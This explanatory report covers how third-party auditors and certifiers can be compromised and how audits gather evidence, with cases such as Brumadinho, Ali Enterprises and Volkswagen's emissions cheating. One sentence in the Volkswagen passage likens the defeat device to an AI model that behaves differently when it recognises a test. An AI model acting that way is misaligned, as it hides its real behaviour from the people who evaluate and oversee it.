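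Engineers express a dam's stability as a safety factor, which is its strength divided by the load on it. At 1, the dam is about to fail. Experts advising Vale had recommended a factor of at least 1.3 for cases where wet waste suddenly loses its strength. This dam's calculated factor was 1.09. A TÜV SÜD engineer wrote in a May 2018 email, obtained by Brazilian investigators, that the dam seemed unlikely to reach 1.3 and that, strictly speaking, his company could not sign. He expected Vale to press for a signature anyway. TÜV SÜD signed, arguing that a lower factor was acceptable. The engineer later told police that he had felt pressure from a Vale manager and feared losing the contract.

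Prosecutors allege that Vale had already replaced another engineering firm, Tractebel, which would not accept the lower factor. If so, TÜV SÜD knew that an auditor who refused could be replaced. TÜV SÜD also sold Vale other engineering work. Brazilian rules did not then set a minimum factor for this calculation, which left room for pressure. The mining regulator adopted a minimum of 1.3 after the collapse.

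The courts have so far established little about the certifier's responsibility. Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide in January 2020, five of them from TÜV SÜD. In 2022 the federal comptroller, an administrative body, fined Vale about 86 million reais for filing a positive declaration when it should have filed a negative one. In Germany, about 1,500 survivors and relatives are seeking about €600 million from TÜV SÜD, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a press release from ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin. The company denies legal responsibility. *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026) reports that a Munich court resumed hearings on 2 December 2026, more than five years into the case. The engineers who attested the dam's stability were among the witnesses due to testify, according to Nascimento's *Engenheiros que atestaram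 estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether TÜV SÜD was liable, and Munich prosecutors had not charged anyone.

### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

Defenders of the usual arrangement reply that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. Suppose an auditor has 50 equally valuable clients, one of which deserves to fail. The auditor will lose that client by failing it, but will lose all 50 if it passes the client and someone finds out. The auditor can therefore expect to lose less business by being honest if the chance of discovery is above 1 in 50.

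This argument is reasonable for a large auditor whose mistakes come to light, but it assumes that discovery is likely enough to deter lying and that the other 49 clients want a strict auditor. If only a dam collapse with a 1 percent chance would expose a false report, the auditor profits from lying. And if the other clients want a lenient auditor, as many drivers in New York seem to, failing one client may frighten them off.

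Reputation had some value even in Gujarat. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 firms that plants had hired to audit them. Fifteen tended to report less pollution than the re-audits found, though the gap was statistically significant for only seven, and a few firms were roughly accurate. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12 percent more per audit than one at the 25th, but with so few firms this difference could be due to chance. Plants with more accurate auditors also received fewer costly penalties, even after the researchers allowed for the pollution the regulator had previously found at each plant.

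The researchers suggest that some cleaner plants paid for an honest auditor because the regulator knew which auditors to trust, and the head of the agency said that it did. Dirtier plants generally bought cheap, inaccurate audits. Reputation therefore supported a few honest auditors in a market where false reports were common. Reputation seems most useful when the party relying on a certificate knows who did the audit and trusts certificates from lax auditors less, which a shopper who sees only a logo can't do.

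### Auditors of carbon offsets

The reputation argument is harder to apply to carbon offsets because buyers may not want a strict auditor either. A carbon credit is supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project, such as protecting a forest, has kept out of or removed from the atmosphere. Companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. The project's developer wants to sell as many credits as possible, the registry's fees depend on the number of credits, and the buyer benefits from low prices.

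Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* that auditors whom project developers choose and pay can't guarantee that carbon credits are genuine. They note that more than 80 percent of issued credits might not reflect real emissions reductions. Besides the financial conflict of interest, they point to self-serving bias, the largely unconscious tendency to read unclear evidence in one's own favour or a client's.

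In a longer report, they examined 95 projects that had seriously overstated their benefits, according to earlier research. All were registered with Verra, the largest voluntary registry, and involved forest protection, rice growing or cooking stoves. The projects had gone through 305 audits. Of the 33 auditors Verra approved at the time, 21 had worked on at least one of the projects, so a few bad firms can't account for the problem.

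REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor* summarises the industry's replies to its critics. Verra defended its system as rigorous, pointed to new methods for calculating credits, and said the critics seemed to have started from their conclusion. The auditors' trade association accused the critics of selective sampling. It also said that auditors check whether a project follows the registry's rules, and that the registry is responsible for the credits it issues.

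Giles and Coglianese chose bad projects to see how many auditors had approved them, and they said explicitly that the sample of 95 was not representative. The sampling complaint would matter if they had used the sample to estimate how often audits fail.

The argument about responsibility is stronger. If Verra's rules allowed a forest project to overestimate how much logging would happen without protection, an honest auditor could apply the rules correctly and still approve too many credits. The study of 95 projects can't distinguish this from auditor bias, because it had no comparison group of auditors paid in some other way. Better rules would fix part of the problem, as Verra says, but auditors would still have to make some judgements, and developers would still choose the auditors. The association's answer also undermines the way the market advertises audits, because if auditors check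 only that a project followed the rules, a buyer can't treat their approval as proof that emissions fell.

Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common pool would remove their dependence on the project developer. Re-audits would be less conclusive than in Gujarat, though, because a second team can recount trees or stoves but can't measure how much forest people would have cut down without the project.

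### What the remedies can do

**Rotation** forces a firm to change its auditor after some years. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and false reports were still common. Rotation weakens long relationships between firms and auditors, but the firm still chooses the next auditor, who has the same reason to please it. The new auditor also has to learn how the firm works. In a small field such as fisheries, rotation should apply to individual auditors as well as to the certification body.

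Banning auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit removes a payment that is sometimes larger than the audit fee. In Gujarat, auditors also worked as environmental consultants. Among plants that hired their own auditors, 44 percent also paid for a consultant in 2010, at an average of about 34,000 rupees, compared with about 23,000 for an audit. With a ban, auditors would have less income to lose by reporting honestly, though they could still lose the audit fee. Plants would lose advice from someone who knows them.

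Fixed fees stop firms from driving the price below the cost of the work, but auditors can still compete on leniency, as the New York garages show. Scheme owners also have to set the fee high enough and revise it, or auditors will spend fewer days on site.

Cooling-off periods make auditors wait before taking a job with a client. US law has required this for some senior financial jobs since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The rule helps when an auditor hopes that a friendly report will lead to a job offer, but it does not affect the certification body's income from clients. A long waiting period may also discourage specialists from becoming auditors.

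Random assignment of auditors has the best supporting evidence, but only in combination with adequate pay and re-audits. To limit the loss of expertise, a scheme owner can draw from a list of auditors qualified in the firm's trade, leaving out any with a conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business.

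Random assignment is harder to introduce in a voluntary scheme, because a firm that objects can move to a scheme that lets it choose its own auditor. Gujarat could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity for failing to submit an audit, but about 30 percent of the plants in the experiment still submitted none in a given year. A private scheme owner needs large buyers, insurers or a regulator to insist on its certificate and reject ones that are easier to get.

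## Collecting the evidence

Even an auditor with no reason to be lenient spends only a few days a year at a firm, and the firm has a lot of control over what the auditor sees. To audit well, auditors therefore need to choose for themselves what to look at, and to compare several kinds of evidence that would be hard to fake all at once.

### From the first document to the closing meeting

Before visiting the valve factory, an auditor reads its procedures, accident reports, customer complaints and earlier audit findings. ISEAL's *'Good intentions are not enough'* describes a workshop where auditors stressed the importance of researching a company before the visit to identify likely problems. Court records about a burst valve may be more useful at this stage than the quality manual, because the factory didn't write them.

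The auditor also asks for a site plan showing every building, exit, storeroom and yard. Comparing it with a satellite image can reveal a shed that the factory left off. During the visit, the auditor can mark on the plan the rooms they entered, so that it shows which rooms nobody checked.

At the opening meeting, the auditor confirms the scope and timetable, and the factory names the employees who will act as guides. This is a good time to ask for complete lists of people on the payroll, orders shipped, gauges in use and complaints received. The auditor can then choose whom to interview and which files to read, rather than letting managers choose the sample by fetching a few typical files.

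It makes sense for the auditor to walk around the site next, before managers have more time to tidy up. What the auditor sees there can also guide the rest of the audit. For example, if valves are stacked next to a test rig that is switched off, the auditor can look up those valves in the test log, ask the operator about them in private, and have some retested.

Before the closing meeting, the auditors compare notes and agree on their findings. They then tell the managers which requirement each nonconformity breaches and what the evidence is. Managers can correct factual mistakes, for example by producing a calibration certificate that the auditors hadn't seen. They shouldn't be able to bargain over whether a nonconformity is major or minor.

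Certification bodies differ in how they carry out these steps. *Certification bodies' interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines* draws on interviews with certification managers, who interpreted the international auditing guidelines differently and gave their auditors different documents to work with.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can prove | How a firm can fake it | What can expose the fake |
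|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as procedures and permits | The firm has a rule, or an authority gave permission | Buy a template, or alter a name or date | Ask the authority that issued the permit, and ask workers to explain the rule |
| Records, such as time cards and test logs | Someone recorded that an event happened | Keep a second set of books, or fill in a month's log in one sitting | Compare them with records that serve another purpose, such as deliveries or bank payments |
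| Observation | The state of the place during the visit | Unlock exits, clean up, send underage workers home | Come back without warning, and look for things that take months to change |
| Interviews | What workers know and have experienced | Choose who speaks, coach them, or punish honesty | Pick names from the payroll, talk away from managers, and listen for identical answers |
| Measurements | A quantity at one place and time | Run the plant slowly, or supply a specially made sample | Choose the sample, bring the instruments, and repeat the test on another day |

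Suppose the valve factory's log shows that one worker pressure-tested 400 valves in an eight-hour shift. If each test takes three minutes and the factory has one rig, the tests would have taken 20 hours. The log alone looks fine, but the auditor can find the problem by timing a test. To hide it, the factory would also have to falsify the number of rigs, the working hours or the number of valves it shipped, and its customers and bank have their own records of some of these.

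Cross-checking works only if the records come from different sources. A test log, a monthly summary and a slide for the management review may all come from one spreadsheet, in which case they count as one piece of evidence.

Some problems leave few traces in records. ISEAL notes that the gender-related failures auditors had identified were either visible, such as a lack of separate toilets, or apparent from documents, such as a missing policy on sexual harassment. An auditor who finds such a policy still doesn't know whether supervisors harass anyone, and can find out only if workers trust the auditor enough to talk.

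### How long the auditors stay

The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) wrote the rules on audit time that accredited certification bodies follow for the main management-system standards. UKAS (2026), the British accreditation body, reports that the IAF's successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation, reissued these rules and those on multi-site audits and remote methods in 2026 without substantive changes.

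Under IAF's *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023), a certification body bases the length of an audit on the number of people who work within the scope. A table converts that number into days, which the body then adjusts for risk and other factors. A food company normally needs more time than a simple manufacturer. The body can't cut the time in the table by more than 30 percent, or schedule longer days so that the audit takes fewer of them. Auditors should normally spend at least 80 percent of the calculated time on the audit itself, from the opening meeting to the closing meeting.

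If the table gives 10 days for the valve factory, the certification body could cut this to 7, with about five and a half for the audit itself. Each yearly surveillance audit takes about a third of the initial time, or roughly two and a half days, which brings the total for the first three years to about 12 days of auditing, including some desk work. Recertification normally takes two-thirds of the time a new initial audit would need.

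Certification bodies have some discretion over how they count staff and which shifts they audit, which matters when they compete on price. They can count people in repetitive jobs, such as cleaners and drivers, as fewer than there are, provided they document their method. For a quality or environmental certificate, they can audit just one shift if they record why they left out the others. An ISO 9001 auditor may therefore never see the night shift, even if most of a factory's faulty products come from it. For a workplace-safety certificate, they have to audit at least one shift outside office hours during the first three years.

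IAF lists the audit-time rules among the documents for further work under Global Accreditation Cooperation, so the figures may change.

### The square-root rule

A certification body doesn't have to visit every branch of a firm with many similar sites, such as a bank. Under the multi-site rules that IAF (2023) issued in June of that year, it can visit the square root of the number of sites, rounded up. For 100 sites, this means:

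- 10 sites at the initial audit.
- 6 sites at each yearly surveillance audit, because the rule multiplies the square root by 0.6.
- 10 sites at recertification, or 8 if the management system has worked well.

The body must also audit the firm's central function each time. These numbers are minimums, and the body must visit more sites if the work is risky or complex. IAF also lists an October 2023 edition, so anyone planning an audit should take the exact wording from the current document.

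Suppose 5 of the 100 sites are in breach and the auditors choose 10 at random. The chance that the first site is compliant is 95 in 100, the chance that the next one is also compliant is 94 in 99, and so on down to 86 in 91 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 58 percent chance of visiting only compliant sites, and so a 42 percent chance of visiting at least one in breach. To raise that second chance to 95 percent, the auditors would have to visit 45 sites.

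| Sites visited out of 100 | Chance of visiting a bad site if there is 1 | If there are 5 | If there are 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (one surveillance audit) | 6% | 27% | 75% |
| 10 (initial audit) | 10% | 42% | 90% |
| 22 (initial audit and two surveillance audits, with no repeats) | 22% | 72% | Over 99% |
| 45 | 45% | 95% | Over 99% |

The rule is reasonably good at finding firm-wide faults but poor at finding a few bad sites. That may be acceptable for late paperwork at bank branches, but it is much less so where one bad site could kill people.

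The real chance of catching a breach is lower, because auditors can visit a bad site and miss the problem. If they miss it half the time, the 42 percent falls to about 23 percent.

Also, only a quarter of the sample has to be random, which means at least 3 sites out of 10. The certification body chooses the others to cover a wide range of sites, considering complaints, earlier results and differences in size and working methods. This can work better than a random draw if the complaints are about the bad sites. But if the firm's own reports lead the auditors to choose seven good sites, only the three random choices can include a bad one, and the chance of that is about 15 percent.

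IAF limits the damage in several ways. Certification bodies can sample only among sites that do very similar work. Otherwise they have to audit every site at the start and at recertification, and 30 percent of them in each year between. One major nonconformity at any site blocks the certificate for the whole firm until the firm corrects it, and the firm can't avoid this by dropping the site from the scope. When auditors find a fault at one site, the firm also has to check whether its other sites have it. A firm with a few bad sites therefore has a lot to lose if auditors find one, though it still has a better than even chance of getting through the initial audit.

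### Announced and unannounced visits

An announced visit ensures that the right people and records are available. It also gives a company time to unlock fire exits, hide a second set of books and tell workers what to say. Under IAF's multi-site rules, a certification body can tell the central office which sites it will visit "on relatively short notice", but it has to leave enough time to prepare.

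The best available figures show that unannounced audits find only slightly more violations than announced ones. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company did all the audits between 2004 and 2009, checking whether suppliers followed codes of conduct on subjects such as child labour, wages, working hours and safety. Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit. Factories had several weeks' notice of announced audits, yet unannounced audits of the same factory found only about 0.2 more violations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

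This doesn't show that surprise visits are useless. Many violations, such as too few emergency exits, take longer than a few weeks to fix, so auditors can find them on either kind of visit. Some factories may also have found out about the "unannounced" visits in advance, or kept the auditors waiting at the gate while they tidied up and unlocked doors, which can take less than an hour.

An unannounced visit can also be predictable. Inspectors of US nursing homes typically don't announce their visits, but they come at fairly regular intervals. Homes make less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approaches, and patients' survival follows the same pattern. According to one economic model, making the timing unpredictable would produce as much extra effort as 10 percent more inspections. Surveillance audits that come at the same time every year have the same weakness.

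A scheme can announce audits of procedures, training and accounts, because managers need to be present, and use surprise visits to check conditions that a firm could change overnight. The contract should require the firm to let auditors in immediately, and auditors should record any delay as a finding.

### When the product recognises the test

Surprise tests don't help if the product can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could recognise a laboratory emissions test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. In the laboratory, the car is on rollers and nobody turns the wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

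In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted two Volkswagen models with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit in a California laboratory. The state's regulator then varied its own tests and pressed Volkswagen to explain the gap. In September 2015, the company admitted that it had installed software that detected tests and reduced emissions during them.

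The laboratory's measurements were accurate, but it was a mistake to assume that the cars would behave the same way elsewhere. Running the laboratory test more often, or without warning, would have produced the same clean result. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping some details of a test secret, changing them between tests and measuring the product in normal use. An AI model that behaves differently when it recognises a test poses the same problem.

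### Remote audits, workers' reports and AI

Auditing by video saves travel and makes it easier to bring in a distant specialist. But whoever holds the camera decides what the auditor sees, so the auditor could miss a locked fire exit just outside the picture. IAF therefore lets auditors of workplace safety use remote methods only to read documents and interview people, not to check how the firm controls its processes and hazards. IAF also plans a document on remote methods for auditing management systems.

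Remote methods can also exclude poorer firms. Auld and Renckens point out in *Eco audits during COVID-19 retain credibility, exacerbate inequities* that many firms in the global South can't count on an internet connection good enough to transfer documents. Firms that have to pay for the technology themselves may drop out of a scheme. Auld and Renckens also found that schemes did more to help existing members than new applicants, which favours firms that already have resources.

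Workers see the factory every day, so a phone survey or hotline can cover the months when no auditor is there. Workers can report, for instance, that a fire door is unlocked only during audits. But managers can tell them what to answer or find out who complained. Workers may also exaggerate because of a pay dispute, or say nothing for fear that the factory will lose a customer. Their reports are probably most useful for choosing which sites to visit and what to check there.

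AI tools will probably be most useful for checking records. An auditor may have time to compare only 30 time cards with payslips. If 5 percent of all the cards are false, a sample of that size has a 79 percent chance of including at least one false card. A program can compare every card, as long as the firm hands over complete data. But a dishonest firm can use the same kind of tool to produce a year of time cards that match the payslips. Auditors therefore need to get more records directly from banks, laboratories and other outsiders, and a match between two files from the firm will be weaker evidence than it used to be.

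### What auditors miss

The results of an audit also depend on who does it. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory by different teams, so lasting differences between factories can't explain their results. The auditing company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, and made sure each team had a qualified leader, so it seems unlikely that the better auditors went to the worse factories.

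| Audit team | Difference in violations found |
|---|---|
| A member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All women, compared with all men | 6% more |
| Men and women, compared with all men | 7% more |
| The best-trained member had taken seven more courses in auditing skills | About one more violation per audit |

Experienced teams also found more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. Having a team member with a graduate degree made no clear difference. The useful courses covered subjects such as national labour law and how to spot a manipulated payroll.

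The researchers could not establish why all-male teams found fewer violations. Auditors told them that factory workers tend to be women, who speak more openly to other women, while managers tend to be men, some of whom find it hard to open up to women. That would explain why mixed teams do well. A scheme owner can use mixed teams without knowing why they find more, but would do better to find out which violations all-male teams miss and train them to look for those.

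These differences average less than half a violation per audit in most cases. Inadequate first-aid supplies and a locked exit each count as one violation, so the study can't show whether auditors missed trivial problems or deadly ones.

It also can't fully explain why auditors found fewer violations on each later visit, with about 2.8 fewer by the fourth audit in the data. Factories may have become safer, or they may have learned what auditors look for. To tell these apart, someone would have to re-audit some of the factories, as the researchers in Gujarat did.

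Inspectors also cite fewer violations when they are tired or want to go home. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 government inspectors in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey. Inspectors cited about 3 percent fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, so the fourth business of the day got about 9 percent fewer than it would have as the first. They also cited about 5 percent fewer when an inspection was likely to run past their usual finishing time. Ibanez and Toffel checked whether inspectors were leaving cleaner places until later and found that this did not explain the pattern.

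For each additional violation at one business, inspectors also cited 1.5 percent more violations at the next. A restaurant can therefore get a worse report because of conditions at the business inspected before it.

The published version of the study, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), estimates that inspectors would detect 11 percent more violations if managers eliminated the effects of the daily schedule and doubled the effect of the previous inspection. Both changes would be hard to achieve through scheduling, so the figure is better read as an indication of the scale of the problem than as a forecast. Private auditors who spend two days in one factory have a different routine, but they can also reach the last workshop late in the afternoon. Certification bodies can schedule the most dangerous areas for the morning and change the order from year to year.

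A long assessment isn't necessarily thorough. *Time to certify* (Renckens and Auld, 2022) examined how long 312 fisheries took to complete assessment by the Marine Stewardship Council's certification bodies. Fisheries that needed more improvement took longer, but the experience of the certification body and lead assessor, together with complaints from outsiders, explained more of the variation, according to Carleton University's *SPPA Professor Graeme Auld and Stefan Renckens publish a paper in Regulation*. The study did not measure what the assessors missed.

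### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi whose main customer was the German discount chain KiK. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certification body RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. A local company had done the audit on RINA's behalf. Many workers died because exits were locked and the windows had bars. A Pakistani court found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire. Auditors could not have been expected to prevent arson, but they could have checked whether workers would be able to escape a fire.

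Each step of an audit offered a chance to find the danger:

- **Site plan.** The building had a wooden mezzanine floor. By comparing the approved plans with the real building, an auditor could have asked who had authorised it and how people would escape from it.
- **Observation.** Managers can unlock a door for a visit, but they can't easily remove bars from windows or add a staircase. Even an announced visit should have raised questions about escape routes.
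- **Records and interviews.** A log of fire drills proves little until workers describe the last drill. An auditor could have picked names from the payroll and asked those workers, away from the factory, which doors were open during a night shift.
- **Measurements.** Setting off the alarm and timing an evacuation takes less than an hour and is hard to fake with a full shift at work.

RINA denied responsibility for the deaths. Even if every exit was open on the day of the audit, RINA was certifying to customers that the factory was safe on other days too, which its auditors couldn't establish by observation alone.

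### The Peanut Corporation of America

In 2008 and 2009, salmonella in products from the Peanut Corporation of America made at least 714 people ill and may have contributed to nine deaths. The company had paid AIB International to audit its plant in Blakely, Georgia, and in March 2008 the auditor rated the plant "superior". According to a 2009 *New York Times* investigation, the company knew the auditor was coming, and he had less than a day to inspect a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. He specialised in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could easily carry salmonella. The audit did not require him to test for it.

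US inspectors later identified 12 occasions in 2007 and 2008 when the company's own tests found salmonella and it shipped the product anyway, in some cases after a second test came back negative. A negative second test means little, because the bacteria are unevenly spread through a batch. If a test detects contamination in 40 percent of contaminated batches, a retest will wrongly clear 60 percent of them.

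An auditor who reads only the test results in the company's files may see just the negative ones. To find any positive results, they could ask the outside laboratories for every result on the company's account and compare the batch numbers with the shipping records. They could also take their own samples from the floor and equipment, and look for ways bacteria might reach roasted peanuts, such as a leaking roof.

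Other auditors had been harder to satisfy. Nestlé sent its own staff to audit the Peanut Corporation's plants in Blakely in 2002 and Plainview, Texas, in 2006. Both times they found serious hygiene problems, including signs of rodents, and Nestlé decided not to buy from the company.

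## Deciding on the certificate and monitoring between audits

A certification body grades each failure its auditors find, decides whether the firm can have a certificate, and then has to notice if the firm gets worse over the next three years. Its job is more formal than that of Nestlé, which could respond to its auditors' findings by buying its peanuts elsewhere.

### Major and minor nonconformities

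ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, grades a failure by its effect. A nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results and minor if it doesn't, according to IAS (2021), an American accreditation body. The definition in ERA's *Major nonconformity*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, includes two situations that could justify the higher grade:

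- There is significant doubt that the firm controls its process effectively, or that its products will meet requirements.
- Several minor nonconformities concern the same requirement and together point to a systemic failure.

At the valve factory, one gauge a week past its calibration date is probably a minor nonconformity if the other 60 are in order. But if that gauge measures the pressure in the final test, the results for every valve tested with it are in doubt, and the nonconformity should be major.

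How much a firm has to prove before it is certified depends on whether its nonconformities are major or minor. The Philippine trade department's *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021) sets out the rules. Before granting a certificate, the certification body has to verify that the firm's remedy for each major nonconformity works. If it can't do so within six months of the stage 2 audit, the auditors have to repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the body only has to accept the firm's plan for fixing it.

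A firm can therefore receive a certificate while it is still breaching a requirement. Someone raised such a case with European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies. A firm had left required topics out of its management review. It added them to its template and promised to use the new method the following year. The certification body closed the minor nonconformity and issued an ISO 9001 certificate. It would check at the first surveillance audit whether the firm had kept its promise. The person who raised the case argued that the 2011 edition of the rules would have required the nonconformity to be graded as major.

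### Why someone other than the auditor decides

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the people who grant, refuse or withdraw a certificate can't be the ones who did the audit. An auditor who has spent several days with a factory's managers may find it awkward to refuse them a certificate, and tends to defend the audit's findings. A reviewer who has never met the managers can ask why a finding is only minor, or why the auditors interviewed nobody from the night shift. If the auditors and the firm can't settle a disagreement about a finding at the closing meeting, they refer it to the certification body.

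This review is limited because the reviewer sees only what the auditors wrote down and works for the same certification body, which wants to keep the client.

The rules are also looser after the first certificate. At a surveillance audit, the certification body can keep the certificate in force based on the lead auditor's conclusion alone, unless there is a major nonconformity or another problem that could lead to suspension. The body must still monitor its auditors' reports in general. But if an auditor wrongly grades a serious finding as minor, that error also prevents the independent review that might have corrected it.

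### How a serious finding becomes a minor one

An auditor can downgrade a finding without lying, by describing it narrowly or by splitting one large failure into several small ones. For example, the same evidence might support either "gauge 14 was out of date", which sounds minor, or "the factory has no working system for calibrating gauges", which sounds major.

Findings are sometimes downgraded because the certification body defines "major" too narrowly. European Accreditation (2020) considered a definition that counted a finding as major only if it had a "crucial impact" on meeting the system's objectives, and concluded that this did not comply with the standard. The standard also forbids auditors from recording a nonconformity as an "opportunity for improvement", a label meant for suggestions.

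The clearest sign of downgrading is the same minor nonconformity coming back every year. Suppose auditors find three gauges overdue for calibration in the first year, four in the second and three in the third. Each time, the factory recalibrates those gauges and the auditor closes the finding. Each report looks harmless on its own, but together they suggest that the factory calibrates a gauge only after an auditor complains.

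Advisera, which sells guidance on ISO standards, describes a rule that a minor nonconformity becomes major if the firm misses the deadline for resolving it. That rule wouldn't help here, because the factory met every deadline. A scheme owner could instead treat a second failure against the same requirement within three years as major, even if it involves different equipment. The scheme owner should make some allowance for size, since a factory with 2,000 gauges will nearly always have one that is late.

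### What a corrective action plan must contain

Recalibrating the gauges is a correction, which deals with the fault the auditor found. Corrective action removes the cause. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the firm to analyse the cause and describe both, within a set time. A good plan also says how far the problem extends and how anyone will know that the remedy worked:

| Part of the plan | The valve factory's answer |
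|---|---|
| Correction | Recalibrate the three gauges |
| Extent | Check every other gauge, and retest valves in stock that passed on the faulty ones |
| Cause | Nobody adds new gauges to the calibration list |
| Corrective action | The purchasing clerk lists each gauge before anyone uses it |
| Person and deadline | The quality manager, by 30 June |
| Proof | After six months, an auditor picks ten gauges from the shop floor and looks for them on the list |

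A plan that only promises to "retrain staff" should make a reviewer suspicious, because it fits almost any failure. A guide to corrective action from UL Solutions (2022), an American testing and certification company, includes real examples of bad responses. In the first, a firm gives the same immediate fix in all three sections of the form.

Auditors aren't allowed to suggest the cause or the solution. If they did, they would be judging their own advice at the next audit.

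The certification body then has to verify that the action worked, either from documents the firm sends or, where necessary, on site. Documents can show that the factory changed its list, but only a visit can show whether the list matches the gauges.

### The three-year cycle and its gaps

The decision to certify starts a three-year cycle of yearly surveillance audits and recertification, which has to finish before the certificate expires. Each surveillance audit covers the firm's internal audits, its handling of complaints, its use of the certificate in advertising, and what it did about earlier nonconformities, and checks a sample of the rest of the system.

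Yearly surveillance audits can be almost two years apart. The first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision, and after that the rule is one per calendar year. If a firm gets its certificate on 1 December 2026, auditors could come in January 2027 and not again until November 2028, 22 months later.

Even if visits are evenly spaced, the valve factory gets about two and a half days of surveillance a year, or roughly 1 percent of its working days. Between visits, it could switch to a cheaper foundry, lose its most experienced tester or start a night shift. The firm must tell the certification body without delay about matters that may affect its system, such as a new owner, new sites or major changes to its processes. TÜV NORD CERT's *Service Description* also requires clients to report major changes before each surveillance audit. Both rules depend on the firm recognising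 that a change is major and being willing to report it. A gradual decline, such as testers skipping a step when orders are late, may go unreported because no one sees it as a change.

### UL's factory inspections

UL Solutions monitors factories much more closely than a management-system certifier does. It grew out of Underwriters Laboratories, which introduced a label service in 1906 for products that needed frequent inspection. Under its *Follow-Up Service Terms* (2024), after testing a design, UL Solutions keeps the product in its published records only as long as the company agrees to further inspection.

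UL Solutions' *FUStart* (2023), a guide for manufacturers, describes what happens next:

1. When a new factory starts making the product, a UL engineer inspects the first production run. The factory can't ship anything with the UL mark until it passes.
2. Engineers then visit without warning, usually at least four times a year for electrical appliances and components. The factory has to let them in immediately.
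3. The engineer compares finished products with a document that describes the approved construction, down to components and materials. They also check the factory's own tests and the calibration of its equipment.
4. UL occasionally takes samples for further testing from the factory, the open market or elsewhere.
5. If something is wrong, the engineer issues a variation notice. The manufacturer has to bring the products into line, remove the UL mark from them or scrap them, and the engineer checks that it did.

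Comparing the product with an exact description is a good way to catch a manufacturer that passes the first test and then switches to cheaper parts. If the factory isn't making the product that day, the engineer finds out when the factory last made it and looks at orders and production plans.

These checks have some weak points. The manufacturer itself normally sends the samples to the laboratory, although the engineer first secures a tag to each set. UL Solutions' *UL Mark Surveillance Requirements* (2023) generally requires factories to keep records for only six months, so if two visits are seven months apart, the oldest records may be gone by the second visit.

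UL also controls the use of its mark. For safety-critical products, manufacturers typically buy labels from UL or a printer it has authorised, and UL may base the number of visits on how many labels they use. UL can also compare label sales with production records. For example, a factory that had shipped 50,000 smoke alarms but bought only 30,000 labels would have to explain the difference. Makers of ordinary appliances can print or mould the mark themselves from approved artwork, which is cheaper but leaves UL without label sales to compare with production.

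Much of this monitoring is also a legal requirement. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, recognises private laboratories that certify workplace equipment. OSHA's *CPL 01-00-004* requires them to visit factories unannounced, with a few exceptions, and to examine a representative sample of each product by hand at least every two years. They must make at least four visits a year if the product is for hazardous locations, or if they suspect the factory is making faulty products or misusing the mark. Other factories can have as few as two visits a year if they have shown that their quality control works.

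Competition between laboratories suggests why a legal minimum matters. FM Approvals' *OSHA mandates unannounced audits* (2020) explains that FM, another certifier, had scheduled its audits with customers "for courtesy and logistical reasons" until OSHA changed the rule. FM planned unannounced audits only for products within OSHA's scope. Eurofins' *Follow-Up Inspections* asks potential customers why they should pay for four visits a year if they qualify for two. Without the minimum of two, a rival could presumably advertise one visit a year. Eurofins still has a point, since extra visits to a well-run factory may find little, and UL earns money from inspections.

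### Other sources of information

A certification body can learn about problems from many people besides its own auditors. ISO/IEC 17021-1 provides for short-notice or unannounced audits to investigate complaints, respond to changes and follow up on suspended clients. It doesn't say how serious a complaint or change has to be, so the scheme owner should set the triggers in advance. These would be reasonable:

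| Source | What it adds | Trigger for a new audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced visit | How the factory runs on an ordinary day | The factory delays entry, or the auditor finds a major nonconformity |
| Market sample | The product as customers get it | A sample fails a safety test |
| Continuous measurement | A record of days when no auditor is there | A reading crosses the limit, or data go missing |
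| Incident report | Failures that caused harm or nearly did | Someone is seriously hurt, or the firm reports late |
| Complaint | Faults that customers and neighbours notice | One complaint has good evidence, or several describe the same fault |
| Outside objection | Evidence the auditors missed or misjudged | An adjudicator finds that the auditors ignored important evidence |
| Whistleblower | What managers are hiding | An insider alleges false records or danger to life |

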